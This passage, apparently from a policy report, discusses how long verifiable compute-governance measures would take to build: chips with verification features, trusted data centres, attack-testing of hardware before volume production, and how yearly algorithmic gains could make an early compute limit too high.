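These estimates assume serious effort. The estimate for new chips is more optimistic than Petrie and Aarne's timeline, which would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Building a data centre that every side trusted to check sensitive claims could also take years of joint work. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

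Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then having the best available attackers test the hardware, and only then manufacturing it in volume. The attack testing is worthwhile even for a government in a hurry, because a flaw found after a million chips had shipped would cause a far longer delay than the test.

The delay also affects what the members should agree to limit. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2027 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ by January 2030. A limit set at the start could be far too high by the time most chips could be used to verify compliance. Governments could begin with inspectors and separate monitoring devices, offer easier licences for added processors from 2028, and require built-in features only in chips whose designs were unfinished.
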